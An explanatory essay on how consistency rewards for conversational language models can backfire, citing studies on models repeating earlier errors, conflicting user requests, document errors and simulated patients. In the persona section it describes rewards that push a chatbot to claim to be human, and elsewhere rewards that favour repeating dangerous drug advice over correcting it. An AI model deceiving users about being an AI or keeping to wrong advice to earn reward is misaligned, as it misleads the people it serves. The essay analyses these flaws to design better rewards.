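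Deciding whether to depart from earlier statements is even harder when the user gives no sign of revising anything, as in the implicit conflicts that Wang and colleagues study. The user who added a late-night jazz show to his family trip may have arranged a babysitter or forgotten about the children. The assistant can't tell which, so it should ask.

Models rarely acknowledge conflicts in a conversation when they reply. Wang and colleagues gave 16 models 60 conversations that each contained a conflict, without telling them to look for one. On average, the models recognized the conflict in 19.8% of their replies, and the best model did so in 31.7%. Noticing a conflict and mentioning it are partly separate skills. Kimi K2.6 labelled 53.3% of the conflicts correctly when asked to classify the messages, but recognized only 31.7% in its replies. GPT-5.5 labelled only 11.7% correctly, but recognized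 30.0% in its replies.

A persona-style consistency reward gives little credit for asking, because a question usually entails nothing and contradicts nothing. To train a separate model that watches for conflicts, Wang and colleagues used a more specific reward:

reward = label + 0.2 × format + 0.4 × attribution

The attribution part of the reward is given for naming the two requirements that clash, but only if the label and format are right. A similar bonus could reward a chatbot for asking, "Will the children be coming to the jazz show?"

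### The model's earlier statement was wrong

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen for a headache. In its second reply, the assistant says the combination is safe. In its eighth, it says this was wrong because taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding.

The line-to-line score from the work on simulated patients would penalize this correction. Taken literally, the formula counts the eighth reply as inconsistent because it contradicts the second, and also the ninth and tenth if they repeat the correction. With ten replies and no other conflicts, the conversation would then score 6/9, or 0.67. If the assistant had repeated its dangerous advice to the end, it would have scored 1. Abdulhai and colleagues trained with the prompt-to-line score instead, so their models didn't have this incentive, but they suggest training with all three scores in future.

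Models already tend to stick to their errors. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. On spatial reasoning problems, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. When seven smaller models answered difficult four-option science questions after ten repetitions of an inserted error, 75% to 99% of their wrong answers matched it. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%.

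The same researchers also asked the three larger models whether they agreed with 56 controversial claims. Without any prompting, fewer than 5% of the answers departed from a model's usual position. The share rose to 18% when the user supported the opposite view, and to 28% when the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

Written reasoning may help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models doing long tasks made more mistakes once their history contained mistakes, and that among models without a thinking step, larger ones were more susceptible. Qwen3's thinking models didn't show this effect, even at turn 100. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost accuracy in the spatial reasoning test, where it had a thinking step limited to 2,048 tokens.

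Neither study trained models to be consistent, so neither shows that a consistency reward would make the problem worse. The closest evidence is in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), where ten models were asked to write something with a particular property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers it. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes from a set that physicians had confirmed, even after controlling for differences in medical knowledge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their estimate implies that a rise of 0.1 in consistency goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

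This evidence is only suggestive. Ten models differ in many ways besides consistency, and the researchers found no significant link between the two within a single model. The association also weakened substantially when they left out one of their twelve tests, which measures whether a model approves an answer with incomplete reasoning, so the pattern may partly reflect leniency. Agreeing with one's own output in a review also differs from staying consistent through a conversation.

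*Position* (2026) takes a more favorable view and argues for training models to be self-consistent in a broad sense, including agreement between a model's behavior and its own evaluation of it. By this standard, the ibuprofen correction is consistent, because the assistant now judges its old advice to be wrong and stops giving it. This seems a better definition than agreement with earlier text. But a model could also meet this standard by judging its bad advice to be good, so the reward would still need an independent check on the judgment.

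Nam and colleagues tried a more direct remedy by training three small models on questions with wrong answers already in the conversation and rewarding only correct final answers. On questions about what people think and feel, with three earlier mistakes in the history, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.0% before training, 48.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69.0% after training with the errors. Qwen3-4B also improved on these questions, but on logical reasoning it averaged 58.4% after training with the errors and 58.6% after ordinary training. The gains also didn't reliably carry over to conversations in which the model had to correct its own real attempts. The training helps a model ignore wrong answers, but the model may still be unable to solve the problem.

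### The document or the user is mistaken

A user might upload a health leaflet claiming that antibiotics cure flu and ask how long to take them. "Seven days, according to the leaflet" may match the document, but it is bad advice because antibiotics don't work against viruses. A better reply would report what the leaflet says and explain that it is wrong.

CANOE trains models partly on false passages, but it has no way to reward the better reply, which reports the passage's claim and corrects it. For the false passage about Super Mario, a short answer of "South Korea according to the passage, but really Japan" would receive no accuracy reward.

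Training a model this way is useful when someone asks about what is in a document, such as the plot of a novel or the prices on a company's list. A document can also be right where the model's memory is out of date. Si and colleagues tested the models on factual questions without any passage to see whether the training had damaged their knowledge, and found that accuracy held up. CANOE therefore seems to change which source a model relies on without erasing its knowledge.

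The test shows that the model can still give the true answer from memory when there is no document. It doesn't show that the model will mention the truth when a document such as the leaflet contradicts it, and nothing in CANOE's reward encourages this.

Models can also be trained to disregard errors in the conversation. In another version of their experiment, Nam and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer to a school science question, and rewarded the model only for giving the right one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, without the suggestions, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer from 71.6% to 14.4%. Training with the wrong suggestions raised it to 91.5%. The other two models did at least as well after ordinary training as before.

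A model needs to learn when to answer from a document and when to depart from it. "What does the leaflet recommend for flu?" is a question about the document, while "How long should I take antibiotics?" is about the user's health. A training set could include both kinds of question and label each with the source that should decide the answer. Questions of the second kind are difficult when a document is attached, because the user may not realize that the document disagrees with medical evidence.

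### A simulated person changes

Alex, the simulated IT technician with imposter syndrome, attributes all his success to luck. Suppose a therapist spends half an hour going through a difficult project with him, and he finally says, "Maybe that one wasn't just luck." The prompt-to-line reward would penalize this reply because it contradicts his persona, even though good therapy is supposed to lead to this kind of change.

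Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to stop simulated patients from recovering almost instantly. They acknowledge that their approach takes a "narrow and static interpretation of identity" that may "penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective".

To be useful for training a therapist model, the patient should improve slowly, for reasons that appear in the conversation, and sometimes relapse. If any kind word cures him, the therapist gets credit for everything it says. If nothing can change his mind, good and bad therapy get the same result.

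The objection applies mainly to the broader definition of consistency, which includes moods and beliefs. Alex's age and job shouldn't change during a therapy session. A reward could therefore penalize any change in such facts, but penalize a change in belief only when nothing in the conversation explains it. Abdulhai and colleagues hope to allow for this kind of development in future work. They also warn that consistency doesn't make a simulation accurate, so a simulated patient who never contradicts himself may still behave unlike real patients.

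### A persona that denies being a bot

A persona can also lead a model to lie. Shea and Yu point out that if a user asks a persona chatbot whether it is a bot, the training encourages it to say no, because admitting the truth would almost certainly contradict its persona. The salesman's five facts don't include "I am human", but they imply it by describing a 40-year-old with a wife and a job. "No, I'm a chatbot" would probably count as a contradiction, while "I'm real, I sell cars" would earn a reward for entailment.

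Shea and Yu recommend telling people before the conversation starts that they are talking to a chatbot, as they did in their own experiments. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the incentive to claim to be human, and a user might forget the notice or never see it. The reward could instead make an exception for sincere questions about whether the speaker is human, and penalize a false answer even if it fits the persona. The judge would need to read the whole conversation to tell whether a question is sincere, because a user writing fiction might ask one character whether another is a robot.

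### What a better reward has to know

A better reward would compare each reply only with the statements that are still in force. If B is the current list of those statements, and C(P) is the detector's probability that the reply contradicts statement P, then

penalty = max C(P), for P in B

When the assistant corrects its advice about ibuprofen, the program replaces the old claim in B with the new one. The conversation then gets a full score, and a later reply that repeated the old advice would fail.

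The hard part is deciding who can change the list. One reasonable division is:

| Earlier statement | What can change it | What the reply should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's request | The user's decision | Follow the change, or ask if it may be an oversight |
| The assistant's factual claim | Better evidence or reasoning | Say that the earlier claim was wrong |
| The contents of a document | Nothing said in the conversation | Report them accurately, and correct them if they could mislead |
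| A persona's age or job | Whoever writes the persona | Keep to it |
| A persona's mood or beliefs | Events in the conversation | Show the change in character |
| A persona's implied humanity | A sincere question | Say that the speaker is an AI |

Without such limits, the list would let a model contradict itself without losing reward, because it could remove any earlier claim by announcing a correction. A correction to a factual claim should therefore count only if the evidence supports it, which requires the reward to measure factual accuracy as well as consistency. A user's insistence shouldn't be enough, or the reward would encourage the model to give in whenever someone disagrees.

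The reward also has to distinguish an open correction from a silent one. If the assistant simply starts advising against ibuprofen, the user may not notice the change, or may not know which version to believe. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a system where a small model starts a reply and a larger one finishes it. If the opening is wrong, the larger model by default adds a sentence beginning with "Correction:". In another mode, it acknowledges the error in a bridging sentence of at most twelve words. The paper recommends the explicit version where the stakes are high, which would include the ibuprofen advice. A changed slogan needs only a brief confirmation, and a simulated patient who is feeling better shouldn't announce a correction.
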